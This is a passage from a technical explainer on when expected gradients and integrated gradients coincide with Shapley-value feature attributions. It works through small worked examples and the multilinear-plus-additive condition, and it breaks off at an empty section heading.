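# When expected gradients equal Shapley values under a data distribution

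## What Shapley values and expected gradients compute

Feature attribution divides a machine-learning model's prediction for one input among that input's features. For example, a lender may want to know how much of an applicant's low credit score comes from her income and how much from her age. One standard method is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 as a way to share the proceeds of a cooperative game. Another is expected gradients, a 2019 method for neural networks. Both compare the input's features with those of a collection of background examples, and popular software presents expected gradients as a way to approximate Shapley values. How good the approximation is, and when it is exact, depends on the shape of the model and on which of several Shapley values is being approximated.

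A model with two features already shows the difficulty. Suppose a shop predicts its takings for a day, in hundreds of pounds, as

$$f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2,$$

where $x_1$ is the number of customers in hundreds and $x_2$ is the average spend in pounds. The day to explain has 400 customers who spend £5 each, so the explained input is $x = (4, 5)$ and the prediction is 20. An ordinary weekday has 200 customers who spend £3 each. Take that day as the baseline, the reference input for the comparison: $x' = (2, 3)$, with a prediction of 6. The two features together account for a rise of 14. How much of it belongs to the customers?

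In an additive model such as $2x_1 + 3x_2$, a given change in one feature changes the prediction by the same amount whatever the value of the other. In a product, the amount depends on which feature changes first. Raising the number of customers first takes the prediction from 6 to 12, a gain of 6, and raising the spend then adds 8. Raising the spend first adds only 4, and the extra customers then add 10. The Shapley value averages each feature's contribution over the two orders, which gives 8 for the customers and 6 for the spend.

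### The Shapley value

In general, a cooperative game consists of a set $N$ of $n$ players and a function $v$ that gives every subset $S$ of them a worth $v(S)$, the amount those players can secure without the others. The Shapley value of player $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

The bracket is the amount player $i$ adds by joining the group $S$. If the players join one at a time in a random order, the fraction in front is the probability that the players who join before $i$ are exactly the members of $S$. Of the $n!$ possible orders, $|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!$ have the members of $S$ first, in any order, then $i$, then the rest in any order. So $\phi_i$ is the average amount that $i$ adds on joining. With three players, $i$ joins first with probability 1/3 and last with probability 1/3. For each of the other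 two players, the probability that only that player joins before $i$ is 1/6.

Shapley's case for this formula was axiomatic. Four properties seem reasonable for a fair division:

- Efficiency: the shares add up to $v(N) - v(\varnothing)$, the whole amount at stake.
- Symmetry: two players who add the same amount to every group receive the same share.
- Dummy: a player who never adds anything receives nothing.
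- Linearity: if one game is a weighted sum of two others, its shares are the same weighted sum of their shares.

Shapley's formula is the only rule with all four properties. The survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) gives the proof, which starts with games that have value 1 when every member of some set $T$ is present and 0 otherwise. In such a game, players outside $T$ are dummies and get nothing, and the players in $T$ are interchangeable, so each gets $1/|T|$. Any game with $v(\varnothing) = 0$ is a weighted sum of these games, so linearity determines every player's share. In the shop example, raising customers alone adds 6, raising spend alone adds 4, and raising both adds a further 4. The two features split that further 4 equally, which again gives 8 and 6.

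### What an absent feature is

Shapley values require a game $v$ that assigns a value to every subset of features, but the function $f$ needs a value for every feature. For example, a day's takings can't be computed from the number of customers without the average spend. Before anyone can compute a Shapley value, they have to decide what the model receives in place of an absent feature. The axioms don't help with that decision, because they apply only once $v$ is defined. The central complaint of *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2020) is that researchers cite the uniqueness theorem to support methods that use different functions $v$ and produce very different attributions. Three choices matter here.

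The baseline Shapley value fixes one baseline $x'$ and takes every absent feature from it:

$$v(S) = f(x_S,\, x'_{N \setminus S}).$$

The notation means that the features in $S$ keep their values from the explained input and the rest take theirs from the baseline. An input built this way is a hybrid point. In the shop example, the two hybrid points are $(4, 3)$ and $(2, 5)$, and the calculation above gave a baseline Shapley value.

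A single baseline is often hard to justify. The marginal Shapley value replaces it with a background distribution $D$, usually the training data, and averages the worth of each group over baselines drawn from $D$:

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim D}\bigl[f(x_S,\, x'_{N \setminus S})\bigr].$$

The Shapley value is linear in $v$, so averaging the games and then computing the shares gives the same result as computing the shares for each baseline and then averaging them. Sundararajan and Najmi call this the random-baseline version, and other writers call it interventional.

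Each draw from $D$ is a whole example. That detail is easy to miss, and it changes the numbers. Give the shop two equally likely background days: the weekday $(2, 3)$ and a clearance day $(8, 1)$, when 800 people came and spent £1 each. With no feature switched on, the average prediction is $(6 + 8)/2 = 7$. Switching on the customers gives the hybrids $(4, 3)$ and $(4, 1)$, with an average of 8. Switching on the spend gives $(2, 5)$ and $(8, 5)$, with an average of 25. With both on, the prediction is 20. The customers therefore receive

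$$\tfrac12(8 - 7) + \tfrac12(20 - 25) = -2,$$

and the spend receives 15. A negative share for the customers makes sense, since 400 is fewer than the background average of 500.

If we instead drew the number of customers and the average spend independently, the background would also contain $(2, 1)$ and $(8, 3)$, days that never happened, and the average background prediction would rise from 7 to 10. The shares would become −3.5 and 13.5, and their total would change too. Sundararajan and Najmi give a smaller counterexample with the same product model, where the background has $(0, 0)$ and $(1, 1)$ with equal probability and the explained input is $(1, 1)$. The shares add up to 0.5 if we draw whole points from the background, but to 0.75 if we draw each feature independently. Shuffling the columns of a dataset is therefore not the same as computing the marginal Shapley value over that dataset,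 unless the features were already independent.

The conditional Shapley value, which some authors call observational, also averages over $D$, but only over examples that agree with the explained input on the features already present:

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim D}\bigl[f(x') \mid x'_S = x_S\bigr].$$

Here the present features carry information about the absent ones. If customers tend to spend less on busy days, then knowing that 400 people came changes the expected spend, and $v$ takes that into account. The marginal version ignores this relationship and combines the 400 customers equally with every background spend. To compute the conditional version, the analyst must add a model of how the features vary together, because neither of the two background days had exactly 400 customers and the dataset therefore contains nothing to average over. Researchers have long disagreed about which treatment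 of absent features suits which purpose, and the definitions do not settle the question.

### From integrated gradients to expected gradients

Shapley values evaluate the model at hybrid points. Gradient methods take another route and follow the model along a straight line. Integrated gradients, which Mukund Sundararajan, Ankur Taly and Qiqi Yan proposed in 2017, moves every feature at once from its baseline value to its value in the explained input. The position $\alpha$ runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input, and feature $i$ receives its own change multiplied by its average partial derivative on the way:

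$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x, x') = \left[\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\bigl((1-\alpha)\,x' + \alpha\,x\bigr)\,d\alpha\right]\cdot(x_i - x'_i).$$

The moving point $(1-\alpha)\,x' + \alpha\,x$ can also be written as $x' + \alpha(x - x')$, the form used below. For the shop and its weekday baseline, the partial derivative with respect to customers is the average spend, which rises steadily from 3 to 5 along the line and so averages 4. The number of customers changed by 2, so its attribution is $2 \times 4 = 8$.

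The method needs a useful gradient, so, as Sundararajan and Najmi point out, it does not apply to tree ensembles, whose output changes in steps. It also needs a baseline, which for images is usually all black. The factor $x_i - x'_i$ is then zero for every black pixel, so black pixels receive no credit, even in the middle of a handwritten 0, where the empty space is part of what makes it a 0.

Expected gradients came out of this problem, together with a practical one. Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, wanted to penalise a network during training for having implausible attributions, for instance attributions that jump about between neighbouring pixels. That requires fresh attributions at every training step, and integrated gradients typically takes 20 to 300 gradient evaluations for a single explanation.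 Their remedy was to average integrated gradients over baselines from $D$ and then to notice that the integral over $\alpha$ is itself an average, over a uniformly random position on the line. The two averages merge into one:

$$\mathrm{EG}_i(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim D,\ \alpha \sim U(0,1)}\left[(x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\bigl(x' + \alpha(x - x')\bigr)\right].$$

We can estimate it by drawing a background example and a position between 0 and 1, multiplying the gradient there by the difference between input and background, and averaging the results over repeated draws. Erion and colleagues found that one draw per example was enough during training, since the errors average out over many steps. Explaining a single prediction takes more draws, which require more computation but don't change the expectation being estimated.

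In the journal version of the paper, Erion, Janizek and Sturmfels take $D$ by default to be uniform over the training set, so that the attributions account for how the prediction differs from the average prediction on the data. They note that other choices of $D$ suit other questions. With only images of the digit 1 in the background, the attributions help explain why the network classified an image as a 7 instead of a 1. With only 80-year-olds in the background, age is no longer the most prominent cause of an 80-year-old patient's predicted risk of death. The marginal Shapley value also allows different choices of $D$, so any comparison between the two methods has to hold $D$ fixed, or it will measure the difference between backgrounds.

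### Why both methods divide the same total

Both methods satisfy completeness: the attributions add up to the prediction minus the average background prediction. For the marginal Shapley value this is the efficiency axiom, since $v(N) = f(x)$ and $v(\varnothing) = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim D}[f(x')]$. For gradients it follows from the chain rule. As $\alpha$ increases, the prediction at the moving point changes at the rate

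$$\frac{d}{d\alpha} f\bigl(x' + \alpha(x - x')\bigr) = \sum_i (x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\bigl(x' + \alpha(x - x')\bigr).$$

Integrate both sides from 0 to 1. The left side becomes $f(x) - f(x')$ and the right side becomes the sum of the integrated gradients. Averaging over $D$ then gives

$$\sum_i \mathrm{EG}_i(x) = f(x) - \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim D}[f(x')].$$

The argument still holds if the function has kinks, such as those in networks of rectified linear units, as long as the line crosses only finitely many of them and does not run along one.

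The shop example, with its two background days, is small enough to work out by hand. Customers are counted in hundreds. On the line from the weekday, the number of customers changes by $+2$ while the spend averages 4, and the spend changes by $+2$ while the number of customers averages 3. On the line from the clearance day, the number of customers changes by $-4$ while the spend averages 3, and the spend changes by $+4$ while the number of customers averages 6.

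| Background day | Customers | Spend | Total | $f(x) - f(x')$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekday (2, 3) | 8 | 6 | 14 | 20 − 6 |
| Clearance day (8, 1) | −12 | 24 | 12 | 20 − 8 |
| Average | −2 | 15 | 13 | 20 − 7 |

The expected-gradients attributions in the bottom row, −2 and 15, equal the marginal Shapley values from the hybrid points. An extra hundred customers are worth the current spend. The Shapley calculation averages this worth at the two ends of the line, the background spend and the explained day's spend, because each order of switching uses one of them. Integrated gradients averages it over the whole line. Since the spend changes at a constant rate along the line, its average is the midpoint of its ends, so the two calculations must agree.

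Completeness does not explain that agreement, because it fixes only the sum of the attributions. Conditional Shapley values have the same sum as marginal ones, since $v(N)$ and $v(\varnothing)$ are the same for both. A library's check that the attributions sum correctly therefore tests the numerical computation, and it can pass even when the attributions are far from any Shapley value. Completeness does constrain the disagreement. Let a feature's gap be its expected-gradients attribution minus its marginal Shapley value. The gaps sum to zero across all features, so if one feature's attribution is above its Shapley value, at least one other's must be below, and a model with a single feature has no gap.

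Integrated gradients and the baseline Shapley value can differ on other models. Sundararajan and Najmi give the example $f = (x_1 + x_2)^3$, with baseline $(0, 0)$ and explained input $(5, 1)$, where the attributions must sum to 216. Integrated gradients assigns 180 to the first feature and 36 to the second, in proportion to their values. The baseline Shapley value assigns 170 and 46. Both are calculated correctly. The two methods match exactly on the product, as they do on all multilinear functions, additive functions and sums of the two, but the cube is outside that class.

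### Where the claimed link comes from

The connection between the two methods predates their use in machine learning. In 1974 Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley extended the Shapley value to games with a continuum of players, each individually negligible. Economists used the result to share costs among users who demand different quantities of a service. Each user pays, per unit demanded, the average marginal cost of its demand as all the demands grow in proportion from zero to their full amounts. Integrated gradients is this Aumann-Shapley charge with the model as the cost function, the features as the demands, and a baseline that can be nonzero.

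Sundararajan and Najmi describe how the ordinary Shapley value turns into integrated gradients. They divide each feature's change from baseline to input into $m$ equal steps and treat every step as a separate player. An ordering of the players is then a walk through a grid from the baseline to the input in the opposite corner. When $m = 1$, the walks follow the outer edges of the box through the hybrid points, and the shares are the baseline Shapley values. As $m$ grows, nearly all random walks stay close to the diagonal, and for a smooth model the shares converge to integrated gradients. With the cube above, one step per feature gives the first feature 170, two steps give 175, and finer steps approach 180. Integrated gradients is therefore a Shapley value for a game with infinitely many tiny players. The derivation does not show that it equals the value of the game with one player per feature,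 which is what people usually mean by the Shapley value.

Expected gradients became more closely associated with Shapley values through software. Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee, two of the expected gradients paper's five authors, had introduced SHAP in 2017 as a framework for Shapley-style explanations, and it later became a widely used library. The library implements expected gradients in a class named GradientExplainer. Its documentation describes integrated gradients as "a bit different from SHAP values", presents expected gradients as an adaptation meant to approximate SHAP values, and refers to the output as estimated SHAP values.

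The assumptions behind that description appear on the library's project page and are still there in the October 2026 release. The SHAP developers write that "expected gradients will compute approximate SHAP values" if the model is treated as "a linear function between each background data sample and the current input" and the input features are assumed to be independent. Captum, an interpretability library for PyTorch, offers the method as Gradient SHAP, with optional random noise on the input. In Captum's *Algorithm Descriptions*, its developers make similar assumptions, namely that the features are independent and that "the explanation model is linear between the inputs and ...".

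Changing "model" to "explanation model" substantially changes what linearity means. In the SHAP framework, an explanation model is a simple substitute for the network that starts from a constant and adds $\phi_i$ for each feature that is present. Every attribution of this kind is linear in that sense, whatever network it describes. Captum's reference page for the same method is closer to this reading, since it describes linearity as "the additive composition of feature effects". Taken literally, that places no condition on the network, so it cannot be what makes the approximation work.

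The SHAP wording assumes that the network is linear between baseline and input, which is sufficient for the two methods to agree but not necessary. If the model is linear, $f(x) = b + \sum_i w_i x_i$, then every partial derivative is constant and both methods give feature $i$ the amount $w_i(x_i - \mathbb{E}[x'_i])$. The match with the marginal Shapley value is exact, and it does not require the features to be independent. The two methods also agree on the shop's model, which is not linear between the weekday and the explained day. Halfway between them, the model predicts $3 \times 4 = 12$, while a straight line from 6 to 20 would pass through 13.

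On a narrower reading, the condition asks for too little. Someone might plot the prediction along the line from baseline to input, see a straight graph, and conclude that the assumption holds. Take

$$f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 + x_1(x_1 - x_2)^2$$

with baseline $(0, 0)$ and input $(1, 1)$. On the line the two features are always equal, the squared term vanishes, and the prediction rises in a perfectly straight line from 0 to 1. Integrated gradients gives 1 to the first feature and 0 to the second. The Shapley calculation, however, also evaluates the hybrid points $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, which lie off the line and where the model's outputs are 2 and 0. It gives 1.5 and −0.5. A straight graph along the line leaves the hybrid points unconstrained, and half of what the Shapley value uses is there.

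Some recent papers repeat the caveat, and others omit it. In *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality*, Cedro and Chlebus (2026) apply Gradient SHAP to image classifiers with up to 300 million parameters, and list feature independence and approximately linear behaviour between baseline and input among its assumptions. Sarpong and Commey are otherwise careful in their survey about which value function each method uses, but they describe Gradient SHAP as an estimator of the expected Shapley value over the data without stating any condition on the model.

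Much of the confusion comes from a caveat that conflates whether expected gradients equals the marginal Shapley value with whether the marginal Shapley value equals the conditional one. Expected gradients and the marginal Shapley value average over the same whole draws from $D$, so for models of the right form they match exactly, however strongly the features depend on one another. Independence matters when comparing the marginal and conditional Shapley values. Sundararajan and Najmi prove that these two are equal when the features are independent, because the present features then carry no information about the absent ones.

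Without independence, expected gradients and conditional Shapley values can differ even for a linear model. Let $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1$, let the background be $(0, 0)$ or $(1, 1)$ with equal probability, and explain the input $(1, 1)$. Expected gradients and the marginal Shapley value both give $\tfrac12$ to the first feature and 0 to the second. In the conditional game, $x_2 = 1$ implies $x_1 = 1$, so conditioning on either feature alone raises the expected prediction from $\tfrac12$ to 1. The conditional Shapley value is therefore $\tfrac14$ for each feature, even though the model doesn't use $x_2$.

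## The condition on the model: multilinear plus additive functions

With a single baseline $x'$ in place of a background distribution, expected gradients reduces to integrated gradients, and the marginal Shapley value reduces to the baseline Shapley value. Sun and Sundararajan (2011), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions*, proved that the two agree for every baseline and every explained input exactly when the model is the sum of a multilinear function and an additive function. This result predates integrated gradients. The agreement for such models follows from a 1972 construction by the game theorist Guillermo Owen. Proving that no other smooth models give this agreement requires a separate argument about areas.

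### Two routes across a box

The baseline and the explained input are opposite corners of a box with one dimension per feature, and the hybrid points are its other corners. In the shop example the box is a square, with the weekday $(2, 3)$ at the bottom left, the explained day $(4, 5)$ at the top right, and the hybrid points $(4, 3)$ and $(2, 5)$ at the other two corners. Integrated gradients follows the diagonal from the baseline to the explained input, changing all the features together. Each ordering of the features gives a path along the edges that changes one feature at a time, and the baseline Shapley value averages over all $n!$ of these paths.

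Any route across the box gives a way of dividing the prediction. If $\gamma(t)$ starts at $x'$ when $t = 0$ and reaches $x$ when $t = 1$, feature $i$ receives

$$\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\bigl(\gamma(t)\bigr)\,\gamma_i'(t)\,dt.$$

The attributions add up to $f(x) - f(x')$ along any path, by the same chain-rule argument as for the straight line. Only one feature changes along an edge, so the integral is the difference between the predictions at the two corners it connects, which is why calculating Shapley values doesn't require gradients.

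The route usually affects the attributions. In the shop example, the two orders of switching gave the customers different amounts of credit, and the diagonal gave exactly the mean of the two because of the form of the model.

### Why the two agree on multilinear functions

A multilinear function has the form

$$f(x) = \sum_{I \subseteq N} c_I \prod_{i \in I} x_i,$$

with one coefficient for each set of features. No feature appears squared or to any higher power. If all features but one stay fixed, the prediction is therefore a straight-line function of the remaining one. It can still curve when several features move together, as the product does along the diagonal.

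Owen (1972), in *Multilinear Extensions of Games*, extended a cooperative game from whole groups of players to probabilities. Suppose player $i$ joins with probability $t_i$, independently of the others. The expected worth of the group that forms is

$$\bar v(t_1, \dots, t_n) = \sum_{S \subseteq N} \Bigl[\,\prod_{i \in S} t_i \prod_{i \notin S} (1 - t_i)\Bigr]\, v(S).$$

This is the multilinear extension of the game. It is linear in each probability, and when every probability is 0 or 1 it equals the worth of one definite group. Owen proved that the Shapley value is the integral of its partial derivative along the diagonal, where all the probabilities are equal:

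$$\phi_i = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial \bar v}{\partial t_i}(t, \dots, t)\,dt.$$

As Liu, Parilina and Zhao (2026) explain in *Leverage-Enhanced Sampling Owen Method for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, the derivative at $(t, \dots, t)$ is the expected amount that player $i$ adds to a group that each other player joins independently with probability $t$. If every player arrives at a time drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, all orders of arrival are equally likely, so the average amount that $i$ adds on arriving is its Shapley value. When $i$ arrives at time $t$, each other player is already there with probability $t$, so the expected amount that $i$ adds is the derivative at $(t, \dots, t)$. The Shapley value is therefore the integral of this derivative over $t$ from 0 to 1.

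To apply this to a model, let each feature independently take its value from the explained input with probability $t$, and from the baseline otherwise. The result is a random hybrid point $Z(t)$. The mean of its $i$-th feature is

$$t\,x_i + (1 - t)\,x'_i = x'_i + t(x_i - x'_i),$$

so the mean of the random hybrid point lies on the straight line from baseline to input, at position $t$. (This is the position written $\alpha$ in the definition of integrated gradients.)

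For a multilinear function, the average prediction over the random hybrid points equals the prediction at their mean. The features of $Z(t)$ are independent, so the expectation of a product of different features is the product of their expectations. A multilinear function is a sum of such products, and therefore

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(Z(t))\bigr] = f\bigl(x' + t(x - x')\bigr).$$

In the shop example with $t = \tfrac12$, the random point is equally likely to be any of the four corners, where the predictions are 6, 12, 10 and 20. They average 12, which is also the prediction at the centre, $3 \times 4$. This equality fails for $f = x_1^2$. If $x_1$ is equally likely to be 2 or 4, the predictions average 10, but the prediction at the mean is 9.

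One step remains, because the methods attribute changes to single features. Since $f$ is a straight line in feature $i$, the quantity $(x_i - x'_i)\,\partial f/\partial x_i$ is exactly the change in the prediction when that feature switches from its baseline value to its explained value. This change is itself a multilinear function of the other features. Its value on the diagonal at position $t$ therefore equals its average over random hybrids of the other features:

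$$(x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\bigl(x' + t(x - x')\bigr) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[v(S_t \cup \{i\}) - v(S_t)\bigr],$$

where each feature other than $i$ belongs to the random group $S_t$ with probability $t$. Integrate both sides over $t$. The left side becomes integrated gradients, and the right side becomes the baseline Shapley value by Owen's formula.

### The Shapley weights from the line

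The same proof works as a direct calculation, which shows where the factorials in the Shapley formula come from. Written out, the expectation on the right is

$$\sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} t^{|S|}(1 - t)^{n - 1 - |S|}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

Only the powers of $t$ and $1 - t$ depend on the position, so integrating along the line requires a single formula, known as the Beta integral:

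$$\int_0^1 t^{s}(1 - t)^{m}\,dt = \frac{s!\,m!}{(s + m + 1)!}.$$

Sun and Sundararajan prove it by integrating by parts. Each step lowers the power of $t$ by one, raises the power of $1 - t$ by one, and multiplies the integral by a ratio of whole numbers. After $s$ steps, only a power of $1 - t$ is left to integrate. With $m = n - 1 - s$, the result is $s!\,(n - 1 - s)!/n!$, the Shapley weight of a group of size $s$. *Comparing Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients for Local Explanation* (Feng, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) gives a shorter version of the calculation for a plain product of all the features.

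A three-feature example from Sun and Sundararajan illustrates the Shapley weights. A firm's spending on an imported good is the quantity times the foreign price times the exchange rate. Between two quarters, the quantity rises from 4 to 5, the price from 1 to 12 and the exchange rate from 1 to 1.5, so spending rises from 4 to 90. The extra unit of quantity adds the price times the exchange rate to spending. That is 1 at the old values, 1.5 if only the exchange rate has changed, 12 if only the price has changed, and 18 if both have. The respective Shapley weights are $\tfrac13$, $\tfrac16$, $\tfrac16$ and $\tfrac13$, which attribute about 8.6 of the rise of 86 to the quantity. Integrated gradients averages $(1 + 11t)(1 + 0.5t)$ over the line from the old values to the new ones and gets the same 8.6. Both methods likewise attribute 62.3 to the price and 15.1 to the exchange rate.

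The match depends on drawing $t$ uniformly between 0 and 1, as expected gradients does. Using only the gradient at the explained input would give 18, 82.5 and 30, which total 130.5. Using only the midpoint gives 8.1, 61.9 and 14.6, which total 84.6. The midpoint figures are the Banzhaf value from game theory, which weights all groups equally and need not add up to the total. Liu and colleagues note that other distributions of $t$ give other averages of this kind. An implementation that samples positions unevenly without correcting for it will therefore not give the Shapley value, even on a perfectly multilinear model.

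### Additive functions

The random-hybrid argument fails for a square, yet squares of single features cause no disagreement. In an additive function, $f(x) = \sum_i g_i(x_i)$, the slope with respect to feature $i$ depends on that feature alone. Whatever the route across the box, and whatever the other features are doing in the meantime, feature $i$ receives

$$g_i(x_i) - g_i(x'_i).$$

Sun and Sundararajan show that, in this case, any complete attribution method must return this amount if it assigns zero to unused features and adds the attributions of two models when the models are added.

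Both methods are linear in the model, so a match on a multilinear function and a match on an additive function carry over to their sum. Feng and colleagues put the result in terms that suit a statistician. Each feature may have a main effect of any differentiable shape, and the model may contain interactions among any number of features, so long as each interaction is a plain product of different features. For example, the two methods agree on

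$$f(x) = x_1^{100} + e^{x_2} + 7\,x_1 x_2 x_3.$$

The curves do have to be continuous. Suppose the shop's takings jump by £50 once it has more than 300 customers, because a supplier then pays a bonus. The gradient of the bonus is zero on both sides of the jump, so integrated gradients leaves out the £50, while the Shapley value credits it to the customers.

### Why no other smooth function works

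Sun and Sundararajan's converse, their Theorem 4.4, states that if the two methods agree on a function for every pair of points, the function must be multilinear plus additive. Their proof for two features also gives a formula for the disagreement. Write

$$g = \frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial x_1\,\partial x_2}$$

for the mixed derivative, the rate at which the effect of one feature changes as the other increases. It measures the local strength of the interaction. For an additive function $g$ is 0 everywhere, and for the product $x_1 x_2$ it is 1 everywhere.

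The diagonal cuts the box into an upper triangle $U$ and a lower triangle $L$. Consider the attribution to the second feature, which runs vertically. The walk that changes this feature first goes up the left side of the box, and the walk that changes it last goes up the right side. At any given height, the slope on the diagonal differs from the slope on the left side by the total of $g$ between them. Adding this up over all heights gives the integral of $g$ over the upper triangle. This is an application of Stokes' theorem, which in the plane turns an integral around the boundary of a region into an integral over its interior. In the same way, the right-hand walk exceeds the diagonal by the integral of $g$ over the lower triangle. The Shapley value is the average of the two walks, so

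$$\mathrm{IG}_2 - \phi_2 = \frac12\left(\iint_U g\;dx_1\,dx_2 - \iint_L g\;dx_1\,dx_2\right).$$

The methods agree on a box when its two triangles contain equal amounts of interaction. If $g$ is constant, the amounts are always equal because the triangles have the same area. For the cube $(x_1 + x_2)^3$, the mixed derivative is $6(x_1 + x_2)$, which increases with both features. On the box from $(0, 0)$ to $(5, 1)$, the upper triangle contains 35 and the lower triangle 55. Integrated gradients gives the second feature 36, which is 10 less than its Shapley value of 46. This gap is half the difference between the amounts in the two triangles.

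The theorem requires the two amounts to be equal on every box. This forces $g$ to be constant, although equality on a single box could be a coincidence. The diagonal of any box passes through its bottom-left and top-right quarters, which are themselves boxes. Subtracting the equalities for these quarters from the equality for the whole box cancels the triangles beside the diagonal, so the integral of $g$ over the top-left quarter equals its integral over the bottom-right quarter. Therefore $g$ has the same integral over any rectangle as over that rectangle shifted right by its width and down by its height.

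Repeating the move carries a rectangle as far to the right and down as we like, and the rectangles can be as small as we like. Since $g$ is continuous, it has the same value at any two points of which one lies below and to the right of the other. Any other two points can both be compared with a third point that lies below and to the right of each, so $g$ has one value everywhere. The printed proof skips this third point. It compares two points of which one lies above and to the right of the other, and its chain of rectangles does not connect those directly, but the extra comparison repairs it. If $g$ equals a constant $c$, integrating twice gives

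$$f(x_1, x_2) = c\,x_1 x_2 + a(x_1) + b(x_2),$$

a multilinear function plus an additive one.

### A test with derivatives

For more than two features, choose a baseline and an input that differ only in features $i$ and $j$. The other features receive nothing from either method, so the two-feature result applies, and the mixed derivative in $i$ and $j$ cannot change as either of them changes. Since this holds for every pair,

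$$\frac{\partial^3 f}{\partial x_i^2\,\partial x_j} = 0 \quad\text{for all } i \neq j.$$

Sun and Sundararajan show that this condition is equivalent to being multilinear plus additive. If it holds, the second derivative in $x_1$ depends on $x_1$ alone. Integrating twice gives a function of $x_1$ alone, plus $x_1$ times a function of the other features, plus a second function of the other features. The condition makes the function multiplying $x_1$ multilinear, and the same argument applies to the last term, which has one fewer feature.

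Each feature may have its own curve, and the other features may tilt that curve or shift it up and down, but they cannot change how it bends. If an analyst plots the shop's predicted takings against the number of customers, once for a low average spend and once for a high one, the difference between the two curves should be a straight line. A model can meet this condition even if extra customers bring diminishing returns, as long as the returns diminish by the same amount at every level of spend.

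The simplest failure is $f = x_1 x_2^2$. Differentiating twice in $x_2$ and once in $x_1$ gives 2. Feng and colleagues work out both attributions for this function, and subtracting their formulas gives

$$\mathrm{IG}_1 - \phi_1 = -\frac{(x_1 - x'_1)(x_2 - x'_2)^2}{6}.$$

The second feature's gap has the same size but the opposite sign. Moving the baseline halfway towards the input shrinks both gaps to an eighth, because the expression is a product of three changes. The gaps shrink quickly as the baseline approaches the input, where almost any smooth model is close to linear.

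Sun and Sundararajan prove that on multilinear plus additive functions, only one attribution method satisfies the counterparts of Shapley's four axioms together with two further conditions. The first is that the attributions must not depend on the features' units or zero points. The second is that a feature whose value increased must never receive a negative attribution if the model's output never decreases as that feature increases.

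Integrated gradients and the baseline Shapley value satisfy all of these conditions on every smooth model, which is another way to see that they coincide on this class. Outside it they differ, so the conditions no longer determine a single method, and choosing one requires a further principle. Sundararajan and Najmi obtain integrated gradients by adding proportionality, which means that when the model depends only on the sum of the features and the baseline is zero, the attributions are proportional to the features' values. They obtain the baseline Shapley value by instead adding demand monotonicity, which means that raising a feature never lowers its attribution if the model never decreases in that feature.

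### Dividing one term at a time

For polynomials there is a quicker way to compare the methods. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Distributing Synergy Functions*, consider a single monomial, measured from the baseline:

$$M(x) = (x_1 - x'_1)^{m_1}(x_2 - x'_2)^{m_2}\cdots(x_n - x'_n)^{m_n}.$$

At position $t$ on the line, every bracket is $t$ times its final value. Differentiating with respect to feature $i$ brings down the factor $m_i$ and removes one power of $t$. If $m = m_1 + \dots + m_n$ is the total of the exponents, then

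$$\mathrm{IG}_i = m_i\,M(x)\int_0^1 t^{\,m-1}\,dt = \frac{m_i}{m}\,M(x).$$

Integrated gradients therefore divides the monomial in proportion to the exponents, while the Shapley value divides it equally among the $k$ features that appear in it. The monomial is zero while any of those features is at its baseline value, so in each ordering the last of them to switch on receives the full value. Each feature is last in $1/k$ of the orderings.

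The two rules divide a term in the same way when every feature in it has the same exponent. This is true of multilinear terms, where every exponent is 1, and of terms in an additive function, where the only feature receives the whole term under both rules. Shifting the zero point of a multilinear function leaves it multilinear, so the rules agree for any baseline.

The cube $(x_1 + x_2)^3$ has terms of both kinds. From the baseline $(0, 0)$ to the input $(5, 1)$ it expands as follows.

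| Term | Value at (5, 1) | Integrated gradients: $x_1$, $x_2$ | Baseline Shapley value: $x_1$, $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1^3$ | 125 | 125, 0 | 125, 0 |
| $3x_1^2 x_2$ | 75 | 50, 25 | 37.5, 37.5 |
| $3x_1 x_2^2$ | 15 | 5, 10 | 7.5, 7.5 |
| $x_2^3$ | 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| Total | 216 | 180, 36 | 170, 46 |

The two methods give the same attributions for the first and last terms but not for the middle two. Compared with the Shapley value, integrated gradients gives the first feature 12.5 more from $3x_1^2 x_2$ and 2.5 less from $3x_1 x_2^2$, a net difference of 10. At the input $(1, 1)$, these differences would cancel, and both methods would give each feature 4.

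The rule extends beyond polynomials to analytic functions, which equal their Taylor series. These include networks with smooth activations such as the sigmoid, but not networks with rectified linear units. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn prove that integrated gradients is the only linear method for these functions that meets two conditions. It divides each monomial among the variables in proportion to their exponents, and its attributions for successive Taylor approximations converge to its attributions for the function.

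They also prefer how integrated gradients divides them. In the function $(x_1 - x'_1)^{100}(x_2 - x'_2)$, with both features 2 above the baseline, the Shapley value gives each feature half of $2^{101}$, while integrated gradients gives the first feature 100/101 of it. They call the equal split "unsophisticated", but it is easier to defend if the goal is to measure what happens when a feature returns to its baseline value, because returning either one reduces the product to zero. The exponent affects how sensitive the prediction is to each feature along the path from the baseline to the input.

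The monomial rule also shows that the converse depends on varying the baseline. With the baseline fixed at $(0, 0)$, the two methods agree on $x_1^2 x_2^2$ for every input because the exponents are equal, even though this function fails the derivative test. Moving the baseline to $(1, 0)$ changes the monomials, and the methods no longer agree. For the input $(2, 1)$, the first feature receives 1.17 from integrated gradients and 1.5 from the Shapley value. Expected gradients uses many baselines, so agreement at one of them is little evidence that it will match the Shapley values.

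### Why linearity is sufficient but not necessary

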